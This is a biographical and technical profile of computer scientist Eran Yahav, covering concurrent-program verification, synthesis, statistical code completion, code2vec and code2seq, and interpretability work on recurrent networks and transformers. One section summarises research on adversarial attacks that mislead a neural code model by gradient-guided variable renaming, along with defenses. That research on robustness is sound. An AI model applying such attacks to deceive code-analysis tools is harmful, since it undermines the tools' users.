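# Eran Yahav: program analysis researcher, Technion professor and co-founder of Tabnine

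## Doctoral work in Tel Aviv and the years at IBM Research, to 2010

Eran Yahav is an Israeli computer scientist who works on programs that examine, check or write other programs. He earned his first degree in 1996 at the Technion, the technical university in Haifa, and his doctorate in 2005 at Tel Aviv University. He was a researcher at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center in New York from 2004 to 2010, then joined the Technion's computer science faculty. These dates come from his Technion biography. *Prof. Eran Yahav*, a profile by the Sofia research institute INSAIT, also mentions his 2020 Robin Milner Young Researcher Award and his co-founding of Codota, later Tabnine.

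Yahav's early work was in program analysis, which automatically determines what a program can do. Static analysis does this without running the program. Program verification is more demanding because it must prove that a program meets its specification, a statement of what the program is supposed to do, on every possible run. Since most programs can reach far more states than any computer could list, such proofs usually rely on an abstraction, a simplified description that covers many concrete states. At IBM, Yahav also began working on program synthesis, the automatic generation of programs from specifications. Codota's products later began using language models, statistical models that predict the next element of a sequence, in this case program code.

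### Any number of threads, any length of list

A Java program can run several threads, which are streams of instructions that share memory and run in an order the programmer does not control. A test tries only one order on one input, so it can reveal an error but cannot show that there are none. Yahav's *Verifying safety properties of concurrent Java programs using 3-valued logic* (2001) proposed a way to cover every order. His doctoral thesis, *Property-guided verification of concurrent heap-manipulating programs* (2004), was on the same subject. The heap is the memory from which a program takes new objects as it runs. Yahav and Mooly Sagiv, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, published a fuller version of the work in 2010 as *Verifying Safety Properties of Concurrent Heap-Manipulating Programs*. Sagiv had earlier worked out the underlying logic for single-threaded programs with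 Thomas Reps and Reinhard Wilhelm.

Their running example is a queue of five items, stored as a linked list in which each item points to the next. Five threads share it: a producer that adds items, a consumer that removes them, and three "approvers" that inspect the first item. They represent the program's state at one moment as a graph with a node for each item and each thread. Labels on a node record facts about that object alone, such as that an item is the head of the queue or that a thread is at a certain line of code. Arrows record relations, such as which item follows which, or which thread holds the queue's lock.

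The tool then merges all nodes that have the same labels. The first and last items keep their own nodes because only they have the labels "head" and "tail". The three items in between merge into one summary node, and so do the three approvers, which are all at their first line. After the merge, some arrows are no longer clearly true or false. For example, the head points to only one of the three middle items, so the logic gives "the head points to the middle" a third value, written 1/2, which means "may be either".

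The shrunken graph describes every queue of three or more items with one or more approvers. Because the list of labels is finite, so is the number of possible graphs, and a search that applies every thread's next step to every graph eventually ends. If none of the graphs it reaches violates the specification, no real run of the program can, provided that the Java statements were correctly encoded as logical formulas. The tool can still raise a false alarm, because a graph may also cover states that the program never reaches.

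The number of false alarms depends on the labels. When Yahav and Sagiv tried the plain method on a queue algorithm that Maged Michael and Michael Scott had published in 1996, the method could not prove that a chain of pointers always leads from the head to the tail, because the merged graph also covered broken lists. They added a label recording whether such a chain reaches each item from the head. This kept items in the queue from merging with items that a thread had created but not yet attached, and the proof succeeded.

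The tool treats a thread as one more object in the graph and the thread's position in the program as one more label, so threads at the same line with the same labels merge just as list items do. Methods that name each thread must fix the number of threads in advance, and they take longer with each thread added. The tool took over 70 seconds to prove that two threads never enter a protected stretch of code together when there were five named threads, and 2 seconds to prove it for an unlimited number.

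Yahav and Sagiv checked four sorts of property:

- threads do not interfere, that is, never use the same object at the same moment while one of them changes it;
- threads do not deadlock, each waiting for a lock that another holds;
- a shared list keeps its proper structure;
- the program performs no illegal thread operation, such as starting one thread twice.

The tool reported three errors across nine small programs, and all three were real. It also solved the "Apprentice Challenge", a test problem in Java verification, by proving in about 120 seconds that a shared counter only ever increases, however many threads update it.

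The examples were small, and the authors modeled them by hand. The method's worst-case complexity is doubly exponential in the number of program lines that the tool labels. The authors said it would not yet scale to programs of realistic size, and recommended it for short, intricate code such as concurrent data structures and garbage collectors, which reclaim unused memory.

### SAFE and the file with two names

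At IBM, Yahav worked with much larger programs, simpler properties and no threads. The properties were typestate rules, which specify the order in which a program may apply operations to an object. For example, a program may not read a file after closing it or use a network connection before opening it. Yahav had studied such rules with IBM researchers while still at Tel Aviv. In *Typestate Verification*, he and colleagues including Field and Goyal proved that some of these rules are intractable to check even when the objects on the heap contain no pointers, while others that look similar can be checked efficiently.

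The IBM project was SAFE, an error-detection tool with the subtitle "scalable verification for heap-manipulating programs". Its central difficulty fits into four lines:

```
in = new FileInputStream("log");
copy = in;
copy.close();
in.read();
```

The last line is an error because `in` and `copy` are aliases, two names for one object, and the program has already closed that object through `copy`. A checker that tracks names instead of objects misses the error because nothing closes `in` under that name.

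A checker that errs toward caution is easy to build but not much use. The fast alias analyses of the time computed which objects a variable *may* refer to, and they treated all objects created at one line of code as a single abstract object. Suppose a loop opens a file, reads it, closes it, stores it in a list and moves on to the next. All the files come from the same line, so they share one abstract object. After the first pass that object may be open or closed, so the checker flags every later read, though each is legal.

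In 2006, Fink, Yahav and colleagues addressed both problems in *Effective Typestate Verification in the Presence of Aliasing* by tracking aliases and file states together. For each abstract object, their verifier records the names that certainly refer to it, the names that certainly do not, and whether other names might. In the four-line program, `in` and `copy` both certainly refer to the file, so the verifier applies the close to that file and reports the read as an error. In the loop, each new file starts a fresh record. The old record then lists the loop variable as certainly not referring to any earlier file, so the verifier does not apply the read to the closed files. When neither list settles whether a name refers to the object, an operation called focus splits the record in two, one for each case.

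Such records take a lot of computation, so the verifier works in stages, and each stage checks only what the faster ones before it could not prove. The first stage ignores the order of operations. If the program never closes a given file, for example, no read of that file can come after a close. The second stage analyzes one procedure at a time, the third looks for abstract objects that stand for a single real object, and only the last tracks aliases in full. On the ten programs that took longest, staging cut the running time by a median of 34 percent, though it made one of them 40 percent slower.

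The team ran SAFE on 17 Java programs with 11 typestate rules, which gave 4,878 places where a rule might be broken. The order-blind check alone cleared 30 percent of them. Tracking the certain aliases brought the figure to 85 percent, and focus raised it to 93. Of the 365 warnings left, 241 came from a single benchmark that kept an output stream in one shared variable. Because the programs were mature, Fink and colleagues assumed that every warning was false, so the experiment measured how much the tool could prove, not how many bugs it could find. Results also varied by rule. SAFE left 13 of 497 places unproved for reading closed input streams, but proved none of the four for sockets, the network connections that are the paper's main example. The analysis also excluded concurrency, the subject of Yahav's thesis.

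SAFE also needs someone to write the rules down. In 2006 Sharon Shoham, then a Technion student, interned at IBM for the summer and worked with Yahav on extracting rules about the order of operations from programs. The resulting paper won a best-paper award at ISSTA 2007, a software testing conference, according to Yahav's Technion homepage.

### From checking programs to generating them

In *AI-assisted development is here to stay*, a Changelog podcast interview from his time as Tabnine's chief technology officer, Yahav said he turned to synthesis because once someone has built a program, "it's just too late to try and fix it," so it is better to generate it correctly. He also corrected the hosts, who had read that he worked on Watson, IBM's system for playing the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He had worked in the Watson laboratory, a few rooms down the corridor from the quiz team, and overheard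 some of its practice games.

Yahav changed direction gradually, doing both kinds of work for some years. Martin Vechev, a Cambridge student, interned at IBM in 2005 and 2006 and worked with him on synthesizing concurrent garbage collectors. The work was part of Paraglide, a project that searched candidate algorithms for concurrent ones that were correct and efficient. Vechev then joined IBM Research and became one of Yahav's most frequent co-authors.

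Vechev and Yahav then moved on to a narrower task, adding missing synchronization to concurrent programs. They worked with Greta Yorsh, whose doctoral supervisors at Tel Aviv had included Sagiv. Their paper *Inferring Synchronization under Limited Observability* (2009) dealt with programs that have finitely many states, and *Abstraction-Guided Synthesis of Synchronization* (2010) extended the idea to programs with infinitely many.

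Vechev and colleagues started from the fact that a proof can fail either because the program is wrong or because the abstraction is too coarse to show that it is right. The usual response is to refine the abstraction and try again. They also allowed the program itself to be changed so that fewer interleavings, or orders of the threads' steps, are possible.

1. Explore the program under the current abstraction. If no run violates the specification, go to step 4.
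2. Pick a violating run, and either refine the abstraction so that the run disappears or forbid the run.
3. To forbid it, list every point in the run where another thread cut in between two consecutive steps of the same thread. Preventing any one of these interruptions rules the run out, so record the condition "at least one of these must not happen". Return to step 1.
4. Find the smallest set of forbidden interruptions that meets all the recorded conditions, and turn it into atomic sections, stretches of code during which no other thread may run.

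A toy program from the paper, slightly rewritten here, has two threads and two variables that both start at 0:

```
Thread 1:  if (y != 0)  x = x + 1
Thread 2:  y = 2;  x = x + 1, then check that x differs from y
```

If the check happens in the same step as the addition before it, the check fails only when thread 1 runs in the middle of thread 2. When thread 1 runs first, its test fails, thread 2 leaves x at 1 and y at 2, and the check passes. When thread 2 runs first, x is again 1 and y is 2 at the check, so it passes. When thread 1 runs in the middle, thread 2 has already set y to 2, so thread 1's test succeeds and x becomes 1. The check then fails because thread 2 raises x to 2.

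Suppose the abstraction records only whether x is odd or even, and merges states that agree on everything else. When thread 1 has finished and thread 2 has just set y, x is 0 if thread 1 went first and 1 if it interrupted thread 2 after the assignment. The merged state records x only as "odd or even", so the analysis reports two runs as violations, the real one and a harmless one in which thread 1 finishes before thread 2 starts.

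The harmless run contains no interruption to forbid, so an algorithm that began with it would have to refine the abstraction or give up. The real run contains exactly one interruption, between thread 2's two steps. Forbidding it removes both the bug and the false alarm, because the state where x is 1 no longer arises and the analysis can keep recording x as even. The analysis can therefore verify the repaired program under an abstraction that was too coarse for the original.

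The same trick can add unnecessary synchronization. In one test program, one thread fills two image buffers while another displays them. Under a coarse abstraction, the prototype, Guardian, added an atomic section to one thread or the other. Once the abstraction tracked which buffer each thread was using, Guardian proved the original program correct. In a program that compacts memory while another process updates it, Guardian still added atomic sections under the finer abstraction. These were necessary because the original code changed a shared variable without protection.

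Vechev and colleagues showed that, for a fixed abstraction, any program the algorithm returns satisfies the specification, and every solution without superfluous atomic sections can be reached by some sequence of choices. Guardian handled each of its five test programs in under ten minutes. The programs were again small, with simple numerical abstractions, and the programming language did not let them create threads at will, which Yahav's doctoral tool had allowed. The method also does not fully address his remark about fixing things too late, because it repairs a finished program. It cannot repair a program whose threads violate the specification even when they run one after another.

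Yahav kept working with Vechev and Sagiv after he left IBM. By 2013 Vechev was at ETH Zurich, and from there he worked with Raychev and Yahav on *Automatic Synthesis of Deterministic Concurrency*, which adds synchronization to parallel programs so that the same input always gives the same output. Sagiv, Vechev and Yahav also wrote a 2011 paper with others on testing concurrent operations. According to Academia Europaea's *Shmuel Sagiv* (Shmuel is Mooly's formal name), the paper changed the design of Java's concurrent library.

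## The Technion and learning from large bodies of code

Yahav joined the Technion faculty in 2010 and is now a professor there. His profile on The Org, a site that compiles career histories, also lists the ranks of senior lecturer and associate professor, without promotion dates.

### Rules from other people's programs

SAFE, the error-detection tool from Yahav's IBM years, needed someone to write down the order in which a program may use a file or a network connection. At the Technion, he looked for such rules in public code. *Programming with Millions of Examples*, a 2011 set of slides by Yahav and Mishne, begins with the trouble programmers have using programming interfaces, the sets of calls through which a program uses a library. Java's class for network connections, for instance, expects a program to configure a connection, start connecting, finish connecting and only then read or write.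 Many existing programs follow this order, so a tool could learn it from them.

Yahav and Mishne called the project PRIME. It relied on static analysis because far more public code can be inspected than run. For each object in a code sample, PRIME recorded the sequence of calls on that object, tracking aliases much as SAFE had. It then shortened the record by merging points that follow the same call, so repeated checks of whether a connection is ready become one step with a loop. Many samples were fragments. If a sample opened a file, passed it to a method whose code was missing and then closed it, PRIME recorded an unknown step in the middle, which other samples might fill in. Finally, it grouped samples that called similar sets of methods, because one library can have several uses.

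The slides compare the goal to "scene completion", a computer graphics technique that fills a hole in a photograph with pieces of others. A programmer would write the line that opens a database connection and leave gaps after it, and PRIME would fill in the calls that create a statement, run the query and step through the results. The 2011 results were preliminary. For a library that reads command lines, 80 percent of the samples used one class, and 74 percent of those fell into a single group. This is evidence that programmers write similar code, but it is not yet evidence that the similarity helps anyone write code.

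The European Research Council funded the project with €1.5 million under its 2013 call for consolidator grants, with Yahav as principal investigator, according to CORDIS, the EU's research project database. In the proposal, he argued that existing synthesis methods built programs from pieces too small to produce realistic code. If the pieces were fragments of existing programs, synthesis would partly become a problem of searching for code that might do the job and checking whether it does. The project's Technion web page, *Programming with Millions of Examples*, lists publications from 2012 to 2019 on subjects including searching compiled programs for similar code and extracting code from tutorial videos.

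### Calls as words, histories as sentences

*Code Completion with Statistical Language Models* (Raychev, Vechev and Yahav, 2014) treated each call as a word and the sequence of calls on one object as a sentence. This let the paper's tool, SLANG, use language models built for ordinary text. Others had already tried predicting the next symbol in a program this way, but SLANG first ran a static analysis, so its model learned from sequences of related calls rather than raw program text.

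1. The analysis extracts sentences from a large collection of programs. It tracks aliases, so calls on one object under two names end up in the same sentence.
2. A language model learns how probable each sentence is. The simpler of two models estimates the probability of a call from the two calls before it. The other, a recurrent neural network, carries a running summary of the whole sentence. The best version of SLANG averages the two.
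3. The programmer writes a program with gaps, and can name variables that must take part in the missing call. The analysis extracts sentences from this program too, now with gaps in them.
4. SLANG proposes calls for each gap, scores the completed sentences, and chooses the combination with the highest average score that fills each gap consistently.

An example from the paper, abridged here, sends a text message from an Android phone and splits it first if it is too long:

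```
sms = SmsManager.getDefault();
if (text.length() > MAX) {
    parts = sms.divideMsg(text);
    ? {sms, parts}        // gap 1
} else {
    ? {sms, text}         // gap 2
}
```

Each object has its own sentence, and `sms` has two because the program can take either branch. SLANG's candidates were these:

| Object | Calls before the gap | Gap | Candidates, with probability of the whole sentence |
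|---|---|---|---|
| `sms` | getDefault, divideMsg | 1 | sendMultipartTextMessage 0.0033; sendTextMessage 0.0016 |
| `parts` | divideMsg | 1 | sendMultipartTextMessage 0.0821 |
| `sms` | getDefault | 2 | sendTextMessage 0.0073; sendMultipartTextMessage 0.0010 |
| `text` | length | 2 | length 0.0132; split 0.0080; sendTextMessage 0.0017; sendMultipartTextMessage 0.0001 |

Taking the top candidate in every row gives an average of 0.0265, but it fills gap 2 with `sendTextMessage` in one sentence and `length` in the other. SLANG therefore goes down the list until both sentences have the same call in gap 2. The best consistent choice has an average of 0.0236 and puts `sendMultipartTextMessage` in gap 1 and `sendTextMessage` in gap 2, which is what a programmer would want. The language model alone would have produced a second call to `length`.

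Raychev and colleagues trained SLANG on 3,090,194 Android methods, which are named blocks of Java code, and tested it on 84 tasks. Twenty were everyday jobs, such as reading the battery level, each with one missing call. Fourteen were harder versions of jobs from the same list, and the last 50 were methods from open-source projects with gaps in random places. The best version ranked the right completion first in 58 of the 84 tasks and among the first three in 76. The 50 tasks with random gaps are probably the fairest test, since the researchers chose the others by hand, and SLANG ranked the right answer first in 31 of them and in the top three in 45.

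The alias analysis improved results about as much as ten times more training data. When trained on a tenth of the methods with the analysis, the simpler language model ranked the correct completion in the top three for 34 of the 50 random tasks, compared with 32 when trained on all the methods without it. The analysis examined one method at a time, so it could not determine that a chain of calls such as `builder.setSmallIcon(...).setAutoCancel(...)` keeps returning the same object, and SLANG failed one task for that reason. SLANG also filled gaps only with calls and their arguments, so the programmer still had to write the loops and conditions.

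SLANG was also much faster than the group's earlier approach, which stored the permitted orders of calls as state diagrams. On one percent of the data, the earlier approach took about three hours, while SLANG with its simpler model took five seconds. The earlier approach also ruled out the correct answer in 10 of the 20 everyday jobs, because it could hardly generalize to sequences that weren't in its examples.

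Codota, which Yahav co-founded, supplied the code snippets for the training. Vechev and Yahav later used SLANG as the worked example in their survey *Programming with "Big Code"* (2016). A page on Yahav's website about *Code Completion with Statistical Language Models* now credits the work with helping to pave the way for the large language models in today's code editors. This is fair as a claim about the general idea, though those models do not depend on SLANG's static analysis.

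### code2vec and code2seq

Uri Alon, then also at the Technion, was the first author of the group's next papers on learning from code. *code2vec* (Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2018), which appeared at the POPL conference in 2019, describes a neural network trained to suggest a name for a Java method from its body. A good name briefly describes what a method does, and open-source projects contain millions of named methods to learn from.

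SLANG had used the order of calls. Alon and colleagues used the syntax tree, the structure that a parser builds to show how the parts of a program fit inside one another. The leaves of the tree are names and values such as `elements` or `true`, and the nodes above them are constructions such as loops and conditions. One of their examples has this body, set here on three lines:

```
for (Object elem : this.elements) {
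    if (elem.equals(target)) { return true; } }
return false;
```

The path starts at the leaf `elements` and climbs through the node for a field of the object to the node for the loop. It then descends through the loop's block, the `if` statement, its block and the `return` statement to the leaf `true`. This path alone describes most of the method, which goes through the elements and returns true if some condition holds. The network gave it a weight of 0.23, more than any other path in the method, and correctly suggested the name `contains`.

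To get there, code2vec samples up to 200 paths from a method. It has a learned vector, a list of 128 numbers, for each path and for each leaf value. It joins the vectors for a path and its two ends, and a further learned step compresses them into one vector, c. Attention then decides how much each path counts. The network compares every c with a single learned vector, a, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

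```
weight of path i  =  exp(a · c_i) / [exp(a · c_1) + ... + exp(a · c_n)]
code vector       =  weight_1 × c_1 + ... + weight_n × c_n
```

The dot denotes the dot product of two vectors, which is larger the better they align. In the last step, the network compares the code vector with a learned vector for every method name in the training data and suggests the name whose vector is closest. Training adjusts all these vectors together. The name vectors also have some structure. For example, the vector closest to those of both `equals` and `toLowerCase` is the one for `equalsIgnoreCase`, which compares two texts regardless of capitalization.

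Alon and colleagues trained code2vec on about 14 million methods from some 10,000 Java projects. They scored the method names it suggested by the words they contained, so `linesCount` counted as a full match for `countLines`. Their measure, F1, combines the share of suggested words that are correct with the share of correct words that the network suggests, on a scale of 0 to 100. code2vec scored 58.4, compared with 49.9 for their earlier method, which used similar paths without a neural network.

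code2vec could suggest only names that it had met whole in training, and it treated two paths that differed in one node as unrelated. Alon, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *code2seq*, a paper for the ICLR conference in 2019, removed both limits. code2seq splits names into words, so `ArrayList` becomes "array" and "list", and a recurrent network processes each path node by node. It then produces its answer one word at a time and weighs the paths afresh for each word. This allows it to compose names that it has never met, and also to write short descriptions.

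On a new dataset of about 16 million Java methods, code2seq scored 59.2. code2vec scored only 42.7, far below its original result. Alon and colleagues attributed the drop to the way the first dataset had been split. It was split by file, so methods from one project could appear in both the training and the test data, often with the same names or even the same code. The new dataset kept whole projects apart, so the lower figure is a better guide to how code2vec would do on an unfamiliar project. code2seq also learned to describe code from 66,015 pairs of questions and C# answers on the programming site Stack Overflow. It scored 23.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with descriptions written by people, against 20.5 for the best earlier system.

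Large language models, which take code as plain text, have since replaced specialized networks like code2seq for completing, naming and describing code. The code2seq results were an early hint of this change. Code2seq led the best text-based competitor by 22 percent on the smallest Java dataset, 13 percent on the middle one and 7 percent on the largest, so knowledge of syntax helped less as the data grew. One of the text-based systems it beat was a Transformer, which scored 48.1 on the largest dataset. Most of today's large language models are also Transformers, with far more parameters and training text.

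Alon and colleagues had also hoped that code2vec's vectors would be useful for other tasks, as word vectors had been in language processing. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) cites a study in which Kang and others found that the vectors may not carry over to writing comments, identifying a program's author or spotting copied code. However, they tested the vectors for single names and values, not those for whole methods.

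### How much depends on variable names

A more basic objection is that code2vec may recognize the names programmers choose rather than what their code does. Evidence in the original paper supports this objection. When Alon and colleagues hid the names and values at the ends of the paths from the trained network, its score fell from 58.4 to 12.3, but it fell only to 40.6 when they hid the paths instead. They acknowledged that code2vec does worse on code with uninformative or misleading variable names.

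In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019), Yefet, Alon and Yahav then tried to fool the network. Renaming a variable does not change what a program does, so it should not change the description. In the three-line method above, renaming `elem` to `upperhexdigits` changed code2vec's suggestion from `contains` (91 percent probability) to `escape` (nearly 100 percent). Renaming it to `musicservice` produced `load`.

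Their method finds such names by adapting the calculation used in training, which adjusts the network's numbers to reduce its error on a fixed program. The attack keeps the network fixed and calculates which change of variable name would push it toward a wrong answer. It tries the most promising names, checks the result and repeats if necessary, which takes a few seconds at most. It needs access to the network or a close imitation of it.

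Yefet and colleagues attacked only methods that code2vec had named correctly. Renaming one variable made code2vec misname 94 percent of them, and adding one unused variable did so for about 78 percent. Random names, with the same number of tries, caused errors in 66 percent, so code2vec was fragile even when the names weren't chosen to mislead it. Forcing a particular wrong name was harder. The attack worked 89 percent of the time for the easiest of ten target names, `mergeFrom`, which is the paper's headline figure, and 17 percent of the time for the hardest, `clear`.

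The attack was less effective against two other networks, which chose the right variable for a blank in a C# program from a handful of options. It changed 42 percent of one network's correct answers and 16 percent of the other's. Mistakes in this task could do more harm, because a wrong choice is a bug that still compiles. In one case, renaming a variable in a different method made the network pick `SourceType` where the program needed `DestinationType`.

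The paper compares several defenses for code2vec. The scores below cover only the methods that the undefended network named correctly, so its score starts at 100 by definition.

| Defense | F1 when not under attack | Attacks by renaming that fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6% |
| Hide all variable names from the trained network | 80.0 | 100% |
| Train again without variable names | 90.4 | 100% |
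| Hide the variable name that fits worst with the rest | 97.9 | 74% |
| Train on attacked examples as well | 95.0 | 69% |

Yefet and colleagues preferred the last two defenses, which reduced accuracy only slightly. Hiding the name that stands out works on an already trained network, while training on attacked examples takes about three times as long as normal training.

The third row matters most for the objection. A network that never had variable names still recovered most of the answers, so code2vec seems to have relied on those names because they were the easiest clue, not because the rest of the code held too little information. This only partly answers the objection, because the retrained network could still use the names of the methods that the code calls, which provide a good deal of information about its purpose.

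### Honors

Yahav received the Alon Fellowship, an award for outstanding young researchers, in his first year at the Technion. He was one of six new faculty members there to win it that year, a record for the institution. His Technion biography also lists the Andre Deloro Career Advancement Chair in Engineering and the European Research Council grant for PRIME.

Yahav received the 2020 Robin Milner Young Researcher Award from ACM SIGPLAN, the programming languages group of the Association for Computing Machinery. The award carries $2,500 and is open to researchers within about 20 years of starting their careers. Vechev had won it the year before. The committee devoted most of its citation, on ACM SIGPLAN's *Robin Milner Young Researcher Award* page, to Yahav's abstractions for verifying concurrent programs and his use of synthesis to generate them or repair them with added synchronization.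 It also called him "an early leader in the area of 'big code'" for applying machine learning to code search, code completion and reverse engineering, and said that this work had influenced other researchers and led to practical tools. His award talk at the POPL conference on January 22, 2021, was about this newer work on machine learning for code. POPL's *Robin Milner Award* (2021) page gives its title as "Structural Language Models of Code".

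## Explaining what neural networks compute, with Gail Weiss and Yoav Goldberg

A network such as code2vec can do well on a test without anyone knowing what rule it has learned. From 2017, Yahav published on this problem with Gail Weiss, his doctoral student at the Technion, and Yoav Goldberg, her other supervisor. Goldberg works on language processing and describes himself on his website as a professor at Bar-Ilan University and research director of the Israeli branch of the Allen Institute for AI. Weiss won a postdoctoral award for Israeli women in 2021, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Gail Weiss*, and then worked at EPFL in Switzerland.

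Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav tried to describe networks with formal models small enough for a person to read. The simplest such model is the finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and each symbol moves it to a state on that list. The state it ends in determines whether it accepts the string. A recurrent network also takes one symbol at a time, but its state is a vector of numbers, so it has too many possible states to list. A transformer processes all positions of its input at once, through a fixed number of layers, and uses attention to carry information between positions.

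### Automata from recurrent networks

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by querying a teacher. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used a trained network as the teacher in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017; ICML 2018).

1. L* asks whether certain strings belong to the language. The method runs the network on each string and returns its answer.
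2. Once the answers fit together, L* proposes the smallest automaton consistent with them.
3. The teacher either accepts the automaton or returns a counterexample, a string on which the automaton and the network differ.
4. L* uses the counterexample to revise the automaton and goes back to step 1.

Step 3 is the hard one because nobody can compare the network and the proposed automaton on every string. Weiss and colleagues used an abstraction, as Yahav had in program analysis. They divided the network's state vectors into regions and treated each region as one state, starting with a single region that covered all the vectors. The method explores this rough model and the proposed automaton side by side. When the two classify a string differently, it runs the network on that string. If the automaton was wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the rough model was wrong, the method splits a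 region and restarts the comparison.

Every counterexample is therefore real, and the network's behavior justifies every state in the final automaton. But the method doesn't guarantee that the automaton matches the network, because the automaton and the rough model can match each other while both differ from the network. In one test, the method accepted a two-state automaton that was a poor match.

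Weiss and colleagues extracted one automaton from a GRU, a common type of recurrent network, trained to recognize balanced parentheses with letters mixed in. The network classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Within 400 seconds, the method found ten counterexamples, most of them more deeply nested than the last, and produced an automaton that handled nesting to depth 8. The automaton agreed with the network on 99.98 percent of the training strings. When they looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the automaton reached only depth 2 and 87.12 percent agreement. One of the ten counterexamples was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, despite its perfect training score.

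The method worked best on networks that had learned a simple rule. Weiss and colleagues trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages that small automata could describe, and recovered the intended language exactly from 36. An older method, which divides the range of each number in the state vector into equal intervals, could not finish within 1,000 seconds on the networks they tried, and its partial automata often had over 60,000 states.

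The method did badly on a network trained to recognize simple email addresses. After 178 seconds, L* had proposed an automaton with 134 states that was hardly better than guessing on the training strings. But the search had already found `25.net` and `2hs.net`, which the network accepted although neither contains an @ sign. The network had scored 100 percent on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The method can therefore be useful for finding faults even when it yields no readable automaton.

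The journal version, *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, appeared online in June 2022 and in the 2024 volume of *Machine Learning*. It extends the method to networks that predict the next symbol and to learning automata from correct examples alone.

### Counting a's and b's

No finite automaton can recognize balanced parentheses at every depth, because it would run out of states for counting the open ones. Whether a recurrent network can do better depends on its design. Recurrent networks can compute anything a computer can, according to an old theorem that assumes infinitely precise numbers and unlimited time. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav dropped both assumptions in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018). Yahav's European grant for PRIME helped pay for the work.

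They compared the GRU with the LSTM, which many researchers treated as nearly interchangeable. Both use gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state survives. For a single number in the state, the updates are roughly:

```
LSTM:  new = forget × old + input × candidate
GRU:   new = keep × old + (1 - keep) × candidate
```

The candidate lies between -1 and 1. To check that a string has n a's followed by n b's, an LSTM can set both gates to 1 and make the candidate +1 for each a and -1 for each b. The stored number goes up to n and returns to zero if the counts match. A GRU can't do this because its new value is a weighted average of the old value and the candidate, which keeps it between -1 and 1. It can fit a limited count into that range, but only by holding its gates at exact intermediate values instead of at their extremes, as the LSTM does. Those intermediate values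 are hard to reach and maintain in training.

Weiss and colleagues then trained small networks of both types, with ten numbers in the state.

| | n a's, then n b's | n a's, n b's, then n c's |
|---|---|---|
| Longest training strings | n = 100 | n = 50 |
| LSTM works up to | n = 256 | n = 100 |
| GRU accepts wrong strings | one b too many, above n = 38 | 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's |
| GRU rejects correct strings | above n = 198 | above n = 63 |
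| Accuracy on random tests, LSTM / GRU | 100% / 87.0% | 98.6% / 86.9% |

The GRU made mistakes even at lengths it had trained on. The LSTM eventually failed too, because its gates never quite reached their extreme values. If each a adds 0.99 and each b subtracts only 0.98, for instance, the error grows with the string's length until the network accepts one b too many. Plots of the LSTM's state still showed one number rising with each a and falling with each b, so the network had learned the counter that the theory describes.

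*On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proved that GRUs with finite precision are exactly as powerful as finite automata, which fits this result. But it proved the same of a simple recurrent network with ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged, and Weiss and colleagues had said that such networks can count. The two papers probably use "finite precision" in different senses. If it also limits the size of numbers, no network can count forever, not even an LSTM. LSTMs and GRUs still differ in practice, because an LSTM's counter can grow far beyond the GRU's narrow range.

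### RASP, a programming language for transformers

Researchers had long used automata to think about recurrent networks, but they had no equivalent for transformers. In *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav proposed RASP, a programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. RASP has no loops that depend on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

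A transformer's attention takes weighted averages, as code2vec's does, but it computes separate weights for each position by comparing that position with the others. RASP splits this into two operations. `select` compares two sequences under a condition and returns a table showing which positions each position selects. `aggregate` uses the table to average another sequence over the selected positions, or copies the value if there is only one. Arithmetic on individual positions corresponds to a transformer's feed-forward parts, which process each position separately.

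This program, slightly rewritten from the paper, reverses a string:

```
length   = 1 / aggregate(select_all, 1 if indices == 0 else 0)
opposite = length - indices - 1
flip     = select(indices, opposite, ==)
reverse  = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the input `abcd`, `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3. RASP has to compute the length, so the first line puts a 1 at position 0 and zeros elsewhere. The average over all positions is 1/4, which gives a length of 4. `opposite` is then 3, 2, 1, 0, and `flip` selects one letter for each position:

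| Position | a (0) | b (1) | c (2) | d (3) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | | selected | d |
| 1 | | | selected | | c |
| 2 | | selected | | | b |
| 3 | selected | | | | a |

Each `aggregate` needs an attention head, a unit that performs one such averaging. The head must be in a later layer than anything the `aggregate` depends on. The second `aggregate` here uses the length computed by the first, so the program takes two layers with one head each. The arithmetic for `opposite` fits into the first layer's feed-forward part. Two independent aggregations could share a layer as separate heads, or share one head if they used the same selection. The result is an upper limit on the layers and heads needed, since someone may find a shorter program. Weiss and colleagues calculated only this layout, not the weights. In 2023 Lindner and others introduced Tracr, a compiler that produces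 the weights.

Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted size and smaller ones. The table gives their average accuracy in percent.

| Task | Predicted layers, heads | Predicted size | One layer fewer | One head fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the input | 2, 1 | 99.9 | 23.1 | – |
| Count how often each symbol occurs | 1, 2 | 99.9 | – | 91.9 |
| Count the symbols that share each frequency | 2, 2 | 99.0 | 40.5 | 73.5 |
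| Sort | 2, 1 | 99.8 | 99.0 | – |
| List symbols by frequency | 3, 2 | 93.9 | 84.0 | 92.1 |
| Check one kind of parenthesis | 2, 1 | 99.3 | 96.9 | – |
| Check two kinds of parenthesis | 3, 1 | 99.7 | 98.8 | – |

The prediction was very good for reversal, where giving the one-layer transformer twice as many heads raised its accuracy only to 41.2 percent. It was much less informative about parentheses, where removing a layer lowered accuracy by one to three points. The program for two kinds of parenthesis also needed an operation that RASP lacks. The prediction was wrong about sorting, because the alphabet was small and fixed, so a single layer could count each symbol and work out the order from the counts.

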